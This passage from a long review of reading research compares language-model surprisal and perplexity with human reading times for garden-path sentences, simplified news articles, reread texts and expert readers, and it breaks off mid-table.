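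Huang and colleagues repeated the test with 2,000 self-paced readers, enough to rank the three kinds of sentence reliably. They wrote 24 sets of sentences in which all three kinds shared the same critical words, and took the fillers from the Provo passages. They computed surprisal with the Wikipedia LSTM and the smallest GPT-2. The table gives the slowdown on the word after the critical one, where it was largest. The predictions are from *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, in which Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) repeated the calculation for the smallest GPT-2 on the same data.

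| Missing cue | Measured slowdown | Slowdown predicted from GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| "who was" | 202 ms | between 10 and 18 ms |
| comma | 150 ms | 18 ms |
| "that" | 64 ms | 10 ms |

GPT-2's surprisals predicted the most difficulty for sentences missing a comma, but readers had the most trouble with those missing "who was". The slowdown from a missing comma also varied between sentences, from 59 to 258 milliseconds, and surprisal explained only part of this variation.

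Readers slowed down much less for a grammatical error than for a garden-path sentence. In sentences such as "Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working", the error slowed them by 57 milliseconds on the following word. No other analysis makes "the doctors stops" grammatical, so readers have nothing to reanalyze. The larger delay in garden-path sentences, which are grammatical, suggests that readers spend the time looking for an analysis that works.

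Many readers misunderstood the garden-path sentences. When Huang and colleagues asked questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?", readers answered only 44% correctly for sentences without "who was" and 37% for those without the comma, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The same readers answered 91% of questions about the filler sentences correctly.

One possible fix is to give grammatical surprise more weight than other kinds when predicting reading difficulty. In *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) calculated a separate surprisal for the grammatical role of the next word and gave it its own weight, but the predicted effects were still too small.

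### Do models keep too many analyses open?

Language models' surprisal values might be too low because the models keep more analyses of a sentence available at once than people do. Suppose the correct analysis of "The girl fed the lamb" has a probability of 0.05, and that "remained" has a probability of 0.1 as the next word under that analysis but only 0.0001 under the wrong one. A reader who keeps both analyses gives "remained" a total probability of about 0.005, or 7.6 bits of surprisal, while a reader who has dropped the correct one gives it 0.0001, or 13.3 bits.

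Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested this on Huang and colleagues' sentences and reading times. They used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict a sentence's grammatical structure along with its words. They trained 20 of these networks and varied the number of analyses kept after each word from 1 to 1,000.

Predicted garden-path effects were largest when the network kept about 2 to 10 analyses. They were smallest when it kept only one, because that analysis was often poor even for the control sentence, which made the critical word surprising in both versions. In the most extreme condition, the experimenters deleted every correct analysis before the network reached the critical word. The predictions were still far below the measured slowdowns.

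The invented numbers above show why. Dropping the correct analysis adds 5.7 bits, which at 2 milliseconds per bit predicts a slowdown of 11 milliseconds. A slowdown of 200 milliseconds would require 100 bits, and the networks give the critical word far less surprisal than that, even under an analysis that makes it ungrammatical. Keeping fewer analyses also made the surprisals fit the ordinary filler sentences worse, so one fixed limit on how many analyses a reader keeps would not suit both kinds of sentence.

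### Where the time goes

Self-paced readers cannot look back, so a longer pause could reflect slower recognition of a word or an attempt to rebuild the sentence. To separate the two, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, tracked the eyes of 368 people who read the same sentences normally. They compared the results with 409 sets of surprisals from a range of models, including Pythia models at many stages of training, GPT-2 models, LSTMs, models with explicit grammar and models with limited memory. As before, they estimated the slowdown per bit of surprisal only from the filler sentences.

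They sorted the readings of each word by whether the eyes next moved forward or back. The table averages over the three kinds of garden-path sentence. For each measure, it gives the largest effect that any model predicted.

| Difference from the control sentence | Critical word: measured | Predicted | Next word: measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word when the eyes then moved forward | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
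| Increase in how often the eyes moved back | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Time until the eyes got past the word, when they had moved back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal accounted for most of the extra time when readers kept reading forward, but almost none of the rereading. Larger and longer-trained models predicted smaller garden-path effects, another case of inverse scaling. Models with explicit grammar or limited memory still underestimated the effects.

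A curved relationship between surprisal and reading time cannot explain the underestimate either. Timkey and colleagues compared words that had the same surprisal under GPT-2 in different kinds of sentence. After filler words of 12 to 15 bits, readers who looked back took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past the following word. After critical words of 12 to 15 bits in garden-path sentences, they took 1,840 milliseconds. Any curve that assigns a single reading time to each surprisal value must be wrong for at least one of these groups. A linear relationship, even with a generous slope of 12.4 milliseconds per bit, would need a difference of 34 bits to reach the low end of the estimate for the 584-millisecond effect. Under the model with that slope, the most surprising word in the experimental sentences had 25 bits.

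The good match for forward reading is weaker evidence than the failure for rereading. The 17-millisecond effect has a margin of error of about 10 milliseconds either way, and for sentences without "who was", the effect on the next word was 33 milliseconds when the prediction was 11. Sorting readings by what the eyes did next may also put many readers who had guessed the right analysis, or hadn't yet noticed a problem, in the forward group. Those readers would slow down less whatever the cause of the garden-path effect.

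### Training a model on the slowdowns

All of these tests use models that learned from text. To test whether any neural language model could reproduce garden-path effects through surprisal alone, Yoshida and colleagues trained three GPT-2 models further on Huang and colleagues' reading times. At each training step, a regression on the words outside the critical region estimated how much reading time to predict per bit of surprisal. The training then adjusted the model's probabilities to bring the predicted reading times for all the words closer to the measured ones.

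In early attempts, the model lowered the surprisal of ordinary words. This raised the estimated reading time per unit of surprisal, which inflated the predicted reading times for the critical words. Yoshida and colleagues therefore penalized changes in that estimate. They also tested each model on sentences it hadn't been trained on, with different ambiguous verbs and critical words.

| Missing cue | Share of slowdown predicted, original GPT-2 | After training on reading times |
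|---|---|---|
| "who was" | 7% | 73% |
| comma | 15% | 73% |
| "that" | 19% | 83% |

These figures are for the smallest model, on the word after the critical one. The trained models also ranked the three kinds of sentence correctly. Training on one kind helped with the others. For example, a model trained only on sentences without "who was" predicted a slowdown of 52 milliseconds for the missing "that", up from 10.

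The trained models fit reading times for ordinary stories and essays better than the originals did, but they predicted the text less well. This matches the inverse scaling results, in which models with higher perplexity fit reading times better. The smallest model's perplexity on Natural Stories rose from 53 to 80, and its score on a test of grammatical knowledge fell from 82% to 80%.

### Relative clauses and memory

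Yoshida and colleagues also tested the method on a difficulty that many researchers attribute to memory, because a method that can make a model imitate any reading difficulty would prove little. People read the verb "followed" more slowly in "The bus driver who the kids followed" than in "The bus driver who followed the kids". The first phrase contains an object relative clause, so a reader who reaches "followed" has to recall the bus driver, who was mentioned before "the kids". Surprisal predicts that people will read the verb faster in the object relative clause, because a verb is almost certain after "who the kids".

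After training on 24 pairs of such sentences, the models reproduced at most 22% of the slowdown at the verb, and in most cases they fit ordinary reading times worse than before. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that their method cannot simulate every reading pattern. But Cotterell proved that for any pattern of difficulty, including this one, some language model fits it, so the limit may be practical, and training on more sentences might have succeeded.

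It is also unclear how much of the difficulty arises at the verb. Huang and colleagues warn that self-paced readers may pause there because of the noun phrase just before it. In the eye-tracking data, readers of the harder version looked back about twice as often from "the" and two and a half times as often from "kids", but less often from "followed". When their eyes moved forward from "the", they had spent 17 milliseconds longer on it, close to the 14 GPT-2 predicted. Some of the difficulty therefore appears where surprisal predicts it, at the first sign of an unexpected clause. But surprisal again predicted far too small an increase in looking back, at most 36% from "the" and 24% from "kids".

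### A cost of reanalysis, or different expectations?

Van Schijndel and Linzen, Huang and colleagues, and both of Timkey's studies favor the view that readers commit to one analysis or a few, and have to build another when a word fits none of them. This takes time beyond the delay caused by the word's improbability. Another possibility is that surprisal theory is right about readers, but the models' probabilities differ from readers' own. Yoshida and colleagues' trained models leave this possibility open.

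If each bit of surprisal still adds about 2 milliseconds, a model that explains a 100-millisecond slowdown by surprisal alone must assign the critical word 50 extra bits, making it about a quadrillion times less probable than in the control sentence. Nobody's experience of English could justify such odds, since sentences of this kind do appear in print. Yoshida and colleagues, like Cotterell, therefore want limits on the choice of model. They suggest restricting its training, for example to the amount of text a person encounters, or requiring evidence that readers hold the competing analyses in mind. They add that both explanations could be true, with surprisal describing how large the difficulty is and reanalysis describing what readers do about it.

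*Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) proposes a measure between the two positions. It keeps the idea that effort reflects a change of belief, but counts only beliefs about grammatical structure. A word's surprisal is the sum of how much the word changes those beliefs and how surprising the word still is once they have changed. "The dog chased the table" has the same structure as "The dog chased the cat", so the unexpected "table" adds mostly to the second part. "Remained" in the example above adds a lot to the first.

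Their program assigns probabilities to possible structures for the whole sentence and measures how much each word changes them. This was the only measure they tested that correctly ranked the three kinds of garden-path sentence by difficulty, even when the slowdown per unit was estimated from ordinary sentences alone. It did best when it gave most weight to the likeliest structures, as one would expect if readers ignore the unlikely ones. It still underestimated the slowdown, and it was no better than the other measures at predicting which sentences of the same kind were harder.

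The evidence currently favors the view that garden-path sentences slow readers through a process separate from word prediction. Surprisal from models trained only on text falls far short of the measured slowdowns. The time it fails to predict is concentrated in rereading, which suggests a distinct activity rather than a slower version of normal reading. Surprisal can describe most of the slowdown, but only in models trained on the slowdowns themselves.

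### One bad sentence in a long text

Strong garden-path sentences are rare in ordinary text because writers usually include the comma or "who was" that prevents a misreading. Huang and colleagues had to search a large corpus of American English to confirm that each of their verbs appeared at least once without such a cue. The examples they found include "Before the cousins moved it was a different story", from a literary magazine. In collections of natural text, such sentences are so heavily outnumbered by simpler ones that they barely affect how well surprisal fits reading times. The straight-line relationship therefore still holds for most of what people read.

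The exceptions matter when someone uses an average to judge a particular text. For sentences like the one about the girl and the lamb, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen report a difference of about 4 bits in GPT-2's surprisal over the three critical words. In a 200-word passage, 4 bits raise the mean surprisal by 0.02 and the perplexity by 1.4%. At 2 milliseconds per bit, they should delay the reader by 8 milliseconds, but the measured delay is more than 300 milliseconds. Even that is small in a passage that takes a minute to read. The misunderstanding is more serious, because a sentence that more than half of readers get wrong would hardly change the passage's perplexity.

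## Original and simplified news articles: does lower perplexity mean an easier text?

Few published sentences mislead readers as badly as the one about the girl and the lamb, so perplexity could still rank most texts correctly by reading ease. Testing this requires a harder and an easier version of the same content, which the comparison of three Chinese texts lacked.

### One article, two versions

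Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) used the OneStop articles for such a test in *Readability Formulas, Systems and LLMs are Poor Predictors of Reading Ease*, later retitled *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*. The texts are 30 Guardian articles (162 paragraphs) that a website for English teachers had published in advanced and elementary versions. A member of the website's staff wrote the elementary versions using judgment rather than fixed rules. The 611 adult participants, 360 of them native English speakers, were randomly assigned which version to read.

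| Average | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paragraph | 119.9 | 97.1 |
| Sentences per paragraph | 5.78 | 5.75 |
| Words per sentence | 20.8 | 16.9 |
| Letters per word | 4.91 | 4.72 |
| Surprisal based on frequency alone | 11.26 bits | 10.98 bits |
| Surprisal in context | 5.01 bits | 4.77 bits |

The surprisals in context come from the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters.

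For each paragraph, Gruteke Klein and colleagues subtracted the simplified version's average reading time from the original's. They did the same with each readability measure's scores, then correlated the two sets of differences. They repeated this with 790 pairs of matching sentences, and with two other signs of ease: how often readers skipped words and how often they looked back.

This test is stricter than asking which version is easier, because a score has to drop most in the paragraphs where rewriting saved readers the most time. A score that dropped in every paragraph, but by amounts unrelated to the time saved, would always be lower for the easier version, yet its correlation with the time saved would be zero.

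### Surprisal against readability formulas

Readability formulas estimate difficulty from features that anyone can count. The best known, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, converts them into a grade at an American school:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

In OneStop, the shorter sentences alone lower the grade level by 1.5. Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested six readability formulas from 1948 to 1975, four newer methods from computational linguistics and two commercial systems that schools use. They also had each text rated by six large language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

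Most of these readability methods correlated only weakly with the differences in reading, and many of the correlations weren't statistically significant. Newer methods did no better than older ones. Average surprisal tended to do best. Word length, word frequency and entropy (the average surprisal of all the words that could come next) mostly did as well as the readability methods or better. Two old formulas, Dale–Chall and Coleman–Liau, came closest to matching these measures, probably because their scores follow word length closely. The gap between the readability methods and the other measures was clearest for looking back, where hardly any readability method had a significant correlation. Results were largely similar for native and non-native readers.

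The language models rated texts from 1 to 100 or assigned them a school grade from 1 to 12, and rewording the request changed little. Whole grades may be too coarse to reflect small improvements to a sentence, and newer models might rate texts better. Still, the surprisals of a model with only 70 million parameters tended to predict reading ease better than GPT-5's explicit judgments. Asking a model how hard a text is differs from measuring how well a model predicts the text, so a good result for one method is not evidence for the other.

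Perplexity did worse than average surprisal, which is its logarithm, probably because reading time rises linearly with surprisal. Halving the perplexity saves the same time per word whether it falls from 128 to 64 or from 16 to 8, even though the first drop is eight times as large. The two measures always agree on which version scores lower, but average surprisal is better for measuring how much easier a text has become.

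Two related scores also did worse than surprisal. One subtracts a word's surprisal in context from its frequency-based surprisal, as in the earlier comparison of "salt" and "coriander". The other uses a model that predicts each word from the text on both sides. Measures of a sentence's memory load, such as the distance between grammatically linked words, also did poorly.

### A small drop in surprisal, a larger saving in time

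The editor's changes lowered mean surprisal by 0.24 bits, reducing perplexity from about 32 to 27. Total fixation time fell by 12 milliseconds per word for native readers and by 32 for non-native readers. On average, the version with lower perplexity was easier to read.

The drop in surprisal is far too small to explain the drop in reading time. At Smith and Levy's 3.75 milliseconds per bit, a drop of 0.24 bits should shorten reading time by 0.9 milliseconds per word. At 6 milliseconds per bit, the upper limit from the eleven-language study, it should shorten it by 1.4. For surprisal to explain the whole effect, each bit would have to add 50 milliseconds for native readers and 133 for the others.

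The surprisals may not be in bits. The paper also lists a perplexity of 49 for the same model on the same dataset, which doesn't match a mean of 5.01 bits, and doesn't explain the difference. If the surprisals were natural logarithms, the drop would be 0.35 bits and the predicted saving would be at most 2.1 milliseconds, still a small part of the 12 milliseconds.

One reason for the gap is that the milliseconds-per-bit figures hold word length and frequency constant, whereas the editor changed both. But these changes can't plausibly explain the whole gap. Frequency-based surprisal fell by 0.28 bits, which would save only 1.7 milliseconds even if each of those bits also added 6 milliseconds to reading time. Word length would then have to account for the remaining 9 milliseconds. Since words became only 0.19 letters shorter on average, each letter would have to take about 47 milliseconds to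 read. At that rate, the letters of an average word would take 231 milliseconds, nearly all the time that readers typically spend on a word at first pass.

Much of the reduction in reading time therefore probably comes from properties of sentences and paragraphs. The milliseconds-per-bit figures come from first-pass times and self-paced reading, while total fixation time also includes later visits to a word. Surprisal predicts rereading poorly, as garden-path sentences show. Shorter sentences may give readers less reason to go back, and the editor also removed details that readers would have had to connect with the rest of the story. Each bit of surprisal may also add more reading time for non-native readers, because a learner may never have seen a word that is fairly predictable to a model trained on billions of words of English.

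The editor changed vocabulary, sentence structure and content together, and perplexity also fell. The experiment does not show that a rewrite that lowers perplexity in another way, such as by replacing an unusual but clear phrase with a cliché, would bring the same saving. It also did not test simplification by software or by editors who follow written guidelines.

The paragraphs also became 19% shorter, which perplexity doesn't measure because it is an average. Suppose a native reader spends 250 milliseconds on each word of the original and 238 on each word of the simplified version.

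| | Original | Simplified | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 32 | 27 | −15% |
| Mean surprisal | 5.01 bits | 4.77 bits | −5% |
| Total surprisal of a paragraph | 601 bits | 463 bits | −23% |
| Time to read a paragraph | 30.0 s | 23.1 s | −23% |

Of the 6.9 seconds saved, 5.7 come from having fewer words to read and only 1.2 from reading each word faster. Total surprisal falls by the same percentage as reading time in this example because both depend mostly on the number of words. But deleting half of any article would also roughly halve its total surprisal, so the total can't show whether the shorter paragraph is better. That depends on whether the reader needed what the editor removed.

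### Thirty-two models

Smaller models usually fit the reading times of single words better than larger ones, so the result might depend on using such a small Pythia model. Gruteke Klein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 31 other models from ten families. The models' perplexities on OneStop ranged from 49 for the smallest Pythia to 8.4 for LLaMA-2 13B.

In one analysis, they correlated each sentence's average surprisal with how easily people read it, across all sentences regardless of subject. In the other, they correlated the differences in these two measures between the original and simplified versions. For each analysis, they fitted a line to show how the correlation changes with the model's perplexity. The table shows the slope of that line multiplied by the difference in perplexity between the models with the lowest and highest perplexity.

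| Measure of reading ease | Rise in correlation from the strongest to the weakest model, sentences compared directly | The same, original compared with simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Total fixation time | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Skipping | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Looking back | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Weaker models predicted reading ease better when the sentences being compared were on different subjects. Inverse scaling thus extends from single words to sentence averages, and results for whole paragraphs were similar. When the sentences had the same content, the weaker models' advantage shrank by more than half for fixation time and disappeared for looking back.

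A likely reason is that large models' unusual knowledge affects both versions about equally. A large model's perplexity can make an article with rare names look easier than it is. But if both versions contain the same names, it understates their difficulty by about the same amount, so the difference between them hardly changes. The choice of model therefore matters less to an editor comparing two drafts of an article than to a teacher ranking articles on different subjects.

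Both versions still have to be scored with the same model, because switching from the smallest Pythia to the largest LLaMA-2 in this comparison lowers perplexity by 83%, over five times the percentage drop from the rewriting.

Most of the traditional formulas had lower correlations when Gruteke Klein and colleagues held content constant by comparing two versions of one text than when they compared texts directly. Some of the formulas' apparent success must therefore come from differences in subject rather than in style. Surprisal, word length, frequency and entropy mostly gave similar results either way.

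### What editors call easy

Before researchers had enough eye-tracking data for such comparisons, they checked readability scores against the levels that teachers or publishers had assigned to texts. Martinc, Pollak and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) tested perplexity this way in *Supervised and unsupervised neural approaches to text readability*. They trained small language models on about 11 million words and punctuation marks from either standard Wikipedia or Simple Wikipedia, an edition for children and learners of English. They also used BERT, a larger model trained mostly on texts for adults, which predicts missing words from the text before and after them.

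The table gives correlations with the assigned level of difficulty. WeeBit contains educational texts for ages 7 to 16, with different texts at each level. OneStopEnglish has 189 articles in three versions each, from the same website as the eye-tracking articles. Newsela has news articles that its editors rewrote for various school grades.

| Score | WeeBit | OneStopEnglish | Newsela |
|---|---|---|---|
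| Perplexity, model trained on Simple Wikipedia | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Perplexity, model trained on standard Wikipedia | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Perplexity, BERT | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.67 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Average sentence length | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Perplexity did worst overall, and BERT's perplexity ranked the Newsela versions in the wrong order, with higher values for the versions that editors had written for younger children. Martinc and colleagues attribute this to BERT's training, since a model trained mostly on adult prose predicts it better than text written for eight-year-olds. The results from the two small models in the table support this explanation, because those models differ only in the edition of Wikipedia they were trained on. BERT also calculates its probabilities differently from the other models, so its results don't directly test perplexity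 as defined here.

To improve on perplexity, Martinc and colleagues gave more weight to the most surprising words. Their score ranks the words of a sentence from lowest to highest surprisal, multiplies each surprisal by the square root of its rank, and averages the results. A sentence with surprisals of 4, 4, 4 and 4 scores 6.1, and one with 1, 2, 3 and 10 scores 7.3, although both have the same perplexity. With the model trained on Simple Wikipedia, the new score's correlations were 0.39 on WeeBit, 0.62 on OneStopEnglish and 0.89 on Newsela.

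Sentence length may explain the new score's success as much as surprising words do. The average weight in a sentence of 20 equally surprising words is 37% higher than in a sentence of 10, so longer sentences score higher even when their words are no less predictable. On Newsela, sentence length alone did better than the new score.

These results are compatible with the eye-tracking study, in which surprisal did better than the formulas, because the measures had to predict different things in the two studies. Editors shorten sentences when they write for a lower level, so a formula that counts words per sentence can identify the level even if the shorter sentences save readers no time. The formulas' correlations of about 0.5 on OneStopEnglish show that they can detect this editing, but the eye-tracking results for similar articles from the same website show that they are poor at predicting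 how much it helps readers.

Surprisal does have some relation to human judgments. In an earlier version of their paper, Gruteke Klein and colleagues compared it with ease ratings for 4,724 excerpts from school reading, which teachers had compared two at a time. Excerpts with higher average surprisal tended to have lower ease ratings. The correlation was −0.43, so surprisal accounted for about 18% of the variation in the ratings.

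Average surprisal can also rise when an editor simplifies a text. In a collection of more than 100,000 sentences from standard Wikipedia and their counterparts from Simple Wikipedia, the simple sentences are shorter and use shorter, more common words. Yet their average surprisal under the smallest Pythia model is slightly higher, at 5.98 bits per word against 5.91 (a perplexity of 63 against 60), so ranking by perplexity would make the simple edition the harder one. The collection is a poor standard, because in about half of the pairs the sentences don't match or the simple one isn't simpler. Still, it shows that shorter, more common words don't guarantee a lower perplexity, and that the drop in OneStop may not carry over to other kinds of text.

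### A school grade in bits

Readability formulas and surprisal have more in common than one would expect from their histories. *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (Ehara, 2026) converts the formulas' coefficients into units of surprisal.

Any formula that adds up a feature of each word, such as its syllables, is equivalent to surprisal under some set of probabilities. This follows from the same construction that Cotterell used to match any pattern of reading difficulty, so the equivalence alone is not evidence about reading. Ehara therefore requires the probabilities to be real word frequencies. Longer words tend to be rarer, and in Ehara's English data each additional syllable goes with about 3.07 more bits of frequency-based surprisal.

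With that figure one can work out what a Flesch–Kincaid grade amounts to:

1. If sentence length stays the same, raising the score by one grade takes 1 / 11.8 = 0.085 more syllables per word.
2. At 3.07 bits per syllable, this is 0.26 bits of frequency-based surprisal per word.

Ehara compared the result with counts of how many root words children know at different ages. Those counts imply that the rarest words in a child's vocabulary become about 0.23 bits rarer each year. The two figures are close, so Ehara concludes that the word part of the formula measures years of vocabulary growth. The match is striking for a formula fitted by regression, but it depends on approximate laws relating a word's length and its rank in the vocabulary to its frequency.

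The sentence-length part of the formula doesn't fit this interpretation. In the 17.6-word sentences that Ehara uses as a reference, one grade corresponds to 17.6 × 0.26 = 4.6 bits per sentence. An extra word of average frequency adds about 10.5 bits, so it should raise the score by 2.3 grades, but in the formula it adds 0.39, about a sixth as much. The other formulas Ehara checked also give sentence length between a quarter and an eighth of the weight this interpretation requires, so the contribution of long sentences to these formulas isn't just the combined rarity of their words.

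In these units, OneStop's editor lowered the vocabulary by about one grade, since frequency-based surprisal fell by 0.28 bits. Even at 6 milliseconds per bit, vocabulary one grade harder would slow a reader by only 1.6 milliseconds per word, less than 1% of a 250-millisecond reading time. By contrast, children's speed at reading aloud rises by about 10% with each school grade. A formula that mainly tracks vocabulary would therefore miss most of what makes people read faster, which may help explain why it predicts eye movements poorly.

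### Easier to read, but not better understood

The makers of the traditional formulas wanted to predict comprehension rather than reading speed, so they fitted the coefficients to comprehension tests or to cloze tests, in which students filled in missing words. A Flesch–Kincaid grade of 8, for example, was meant to mark a text on which half of eighth-grade students could fill in at least 35% of the gaps. A formula that predicts eye movements badly can therefore still serve its original purpose. Gruteke Klein and colleagues' results count against using such a formula to measure reading ease, which is only one part of what people mean by readability.

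Reading ease and comprehension don't always go together. Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite three studies in which adult native speakers read one version of a text substantially more easily than another but did about equally well on questions about them. Such readers may understand an ordinary news article in either version, and they can make up for harder writing by slowing down or rereading. In that case, simplification saves them effort without changing what they learn. Many readers of garden-path sentences, however, spent much longer and still got the meaning wrong.

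The questions limit what such studies can detect. OneStop uses the same three questions for both versions of a paragraph, so the answers have to be in both. The questions therefore can't measure what readers of the simplified version missed because the editor had cut it. A few multiple-choice questions also can't cover everything a paragraph says, and a study that asked people to recall the text later might find a difference.

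Eye movements are also ambiguous because people may linger on a passage that interests them, or read quickly because they know the subject or have stopped paying attention. Assigning versions at random and averaging over hundreds of readers removes much of this variation, but not differences that the editing itself causes. If the editor cut the most vivid details, readers might move faster partly because the text was less interesting.

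All the participants were adults reading English news, whereas schools use readability scores mainly to choose texts for children. An adult native speaker who slows down at a rare word usually works out what it means, but a child who has never met the word may look at it for just as long and still not understand it. Simpler vocabulary could therefore improve children's understanding even where it saves little reading time.

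## Reading with a question in mind, reading twice and reading as an expert

In most of the experiments so far, people read an unfamiliar text once and had no goal beyond understanding it. Someone checking reasoning usually knows the question in advance, goes back over difficult steps and may know the subject well. These differences affect reading, but a text's perplexity stays the same unless the model or its context changes.

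### Knowing the question

In *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking*, Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024) studied two of these conditions with the 360 native English speakers in OneStop. Half of them saw the question about each paragraph only after reading it, and the other half also saw it beforehand, without the answer choices. Everyone read ten articles, then immediately reread the tenth, followed by one of the first nine, with new questions for both.

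Gruteke Klein and colleagues first calculated surprisal in the usual way, from the preceding words of the paragraph. Of 30 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, the smallest Pythia model fit the reading times best. First-pass time rose roughly linearly with this model's surprisal in every condition. The rise was less steep for readers who knew the question, and surprisal predicted their reading times less well.

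They then put the question before the paragraph to give the model the same information as the reader. The fit did not improve significantly, even when they also gave the model instructions like those given to the participants. This is unexpected, because after a question like "When did the thief return the violin?", a date should be more predictable for both a reader and a model.

One possible reason is that a question changes what people choose to read carefully. Someone looking for the date may skim the history of the violin, however surprising its words are, and then read the date twice. Gruteke Klein and colleagues point out that people may skim a passage, whatever its difficulty, because it is irrelevant to their goal. In that case, better probabilities would not help much. They also say that current models may represent the reader's task poorly and that later ones may do better. All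 30 models date from 2024 or earlier.

Knowing the question also helped people answer it. Using the same data, Meiri and Berzak (2024) report in *Déjà Vu* that 86.9% of answers were correct after a first reading with the question in mind, against 81.2% without it. Both groups read the same paragraphs, so the perplexities were the same too. Surprisal is still useful for comparing texts when readers know the question. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* reports that surprisal's advantage over readability formulas also held for these readers.

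### Reading the same text again

Between 5% and 20% of eye movements during reading jump back to earlier text, according to *An information-theoretic analysis of targeted regressions during reading* (Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024). Many people also reread whole texts. In a survey cited by Meiri and Berzak, 84% of American college students listed rereading among their ways of studying.

In OneStop, people read much faster the second time, skipping more words and looking back less often. Surprising words still slowed them down, but less than before. Among readers who didn't see the question in advance, correct answers rose from 81.2% to 84.1%. These readers sped up slightly less when other articles came between the two readings, but the number of articles made no difference, so they evidently remembered something useful for most of an hour.

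To imitate a second reading, Gruteke Klein and colleagues gave the model the whole paragraph and then calculated surprisals for a second copy. These surprisals were close to zero, and in nearly all tests they did not significantly improve the prediction of reading times. Surprisals calculated without the first copy did predict the same reading times, so a shortage of data cannot explain the result. The result was similar for all the models, including a LLaMA-2 model with 70 billion parameters.

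The model received the second copy immediately after the first, whereas participants in the experiment had read at least three other paragraphs in between. When Gruteke Klein and colleagues added those paragraphs to the input of the smallest Pythia model, the surprisals still had no predictive value. Their models' context windows were too short to test the rereading of earlier articles.

Under Levy's bottleneck argument, describing the reader's context more accurately should give more accurate surprisals and therefore a better fit, but here it made the fit worse. Gruteke Klein and colleagues treat this as a possible challenge to the theory, but it could also mean that the model retains the first copy in a way that readers don't. Research on how models process repeated text supports the second explanation.

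### Why a model can copy and a reader can't

A transformer contains attention heads, components that select earlier tokens and carry information from them to the current position. Some of these, known as induction heads, select the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Suppose a story contains the sentence "The thief hid the violin" twice. When the model reaches the second "thief", an induction head selects the "hid" that followed the first and makes "hid" more probable. The surprisal of "hid" might be 8 bits the first time and almost none the second. The first copy can be hundreds of tokens back, as long as it is within the model's context window.

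Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, compared this ability with people's memory. They showed 100 people passages of 40 to 100 words, one word at a time, and repeated each passage up to three times without a break. Every 13 words or so, participants had to type the next word. GPT-2 and the participants did about equally well on the first showing, but from the second on, GPT-2 was almost always right, while people improved gradually. In one passage, the correlation between which words people and GPT-2 got right fell from 0.87 on the first showing to 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. The participants knew the passages would repeat, so the difference wasn't due to their failing to notice the repetition.

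Vaidya and colleagues found that the copying began in the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers. They changed the attention heads in that layer to give more weight to recent words, and set the strength of the change by fitting it to people's answers on one passage. On the other passages, GPT-2's accuracy then came closer to people's from the second time a passage was shown, but the model predicted new text less well.

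Thamma and Heilbron found that fading memory worsened a model's fit to reading times for texts that people read once, so forgetting is not a general remedy. Another approach is to let a model learn from a text without copying it. In *A Neural Model of Adaptation in Reading*, van Schijndel and Linzen (2018) predicted reading times better with a model that adapted to the text as it went along.

Copying lowers the perplexity of any document that repeats text. Suppose a 300-word document has a mean surprisal of 5 bits, and we add a second copy of its first 100 words at the end. Suppose also that the model assigns each repeated word a surprisal of 0.1 bits, and that people take 250 milliseconds to read a new word and 150 to read a repeated one.

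| | Original document | With 100 words repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 300 | 400 |
| Total surprisal | 1,500 bits | 1,510 bits |
| Mean surprisal | 5.0 bits | 3.8 bits |
| Perplexity | 32 | 13.7 |
| Reading time | 75 s | 90 s |

The perplexity falls by more than half, although the document contains nothing new and takes 15 seconds longer to read. If the model scored each paragraph separately, the repeated words would keep their original surprisals and the perplexity would stay at about 32. A reasoning trace that keeps restating the problem could therefore have a low perplexity only because the model has the earlier text in its context.

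### Experts and novices

Škrjanec, Broy and Demberg (2023), in *Expert-adapted language models improve the fit to reading times*, analyzed the eye movements of 43 biology students and 32 physics students, all native German speakers. Each student read six biology and six physics textbook passages, in which about a fifth of the words were technical terms. Students counted as experts in their own subject and novices in the other, which separates the effect of expertise from that of general reading speed.

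Škrjanec and Demberg (2026) found in *Language models that match reader experience are better predictors of reading times* that experts read faster than novices, by an average of 11 milliseconds per word in first-pass time, 23 in go-past time and 81 in total fixation time. These averages weight technical terms and common words equally, so they overstate the saving for a typical word. In the regression, experts spent about 20% less total time than novices on technical terms and about 10% less on common words. On the first pass, they saved about 8% on technical terms and almost nothing on common words. Most of their advantage therefore came from spending less time rereading.

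Škrjanec and colleagues trained a German GPT-2 further on Wikipedia articles about biology or physics to imitate each group's expectations. The specialist models' surprisals correlated at 0.97 with the general model's, but the small difference still improved predictions of reading times. It helped most when experts read technical terms from their own field. Even then, experts read faster than the surprisals predicted, so the models captured only part of their advantage.

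A specialist model can be chosen to match either the text or the reader. When a biology student reads about physics, a physics model predicts the text better, but a biology model's predictions should be closer to what the student expects. Škrjanec and Demberg compared the two choices using newly trained models.

| Source of surprisal | Gain, first-pass time | Gain, go-past time | Gain, total fixation time |
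|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 77.2 | 110.6 | 141.3 |
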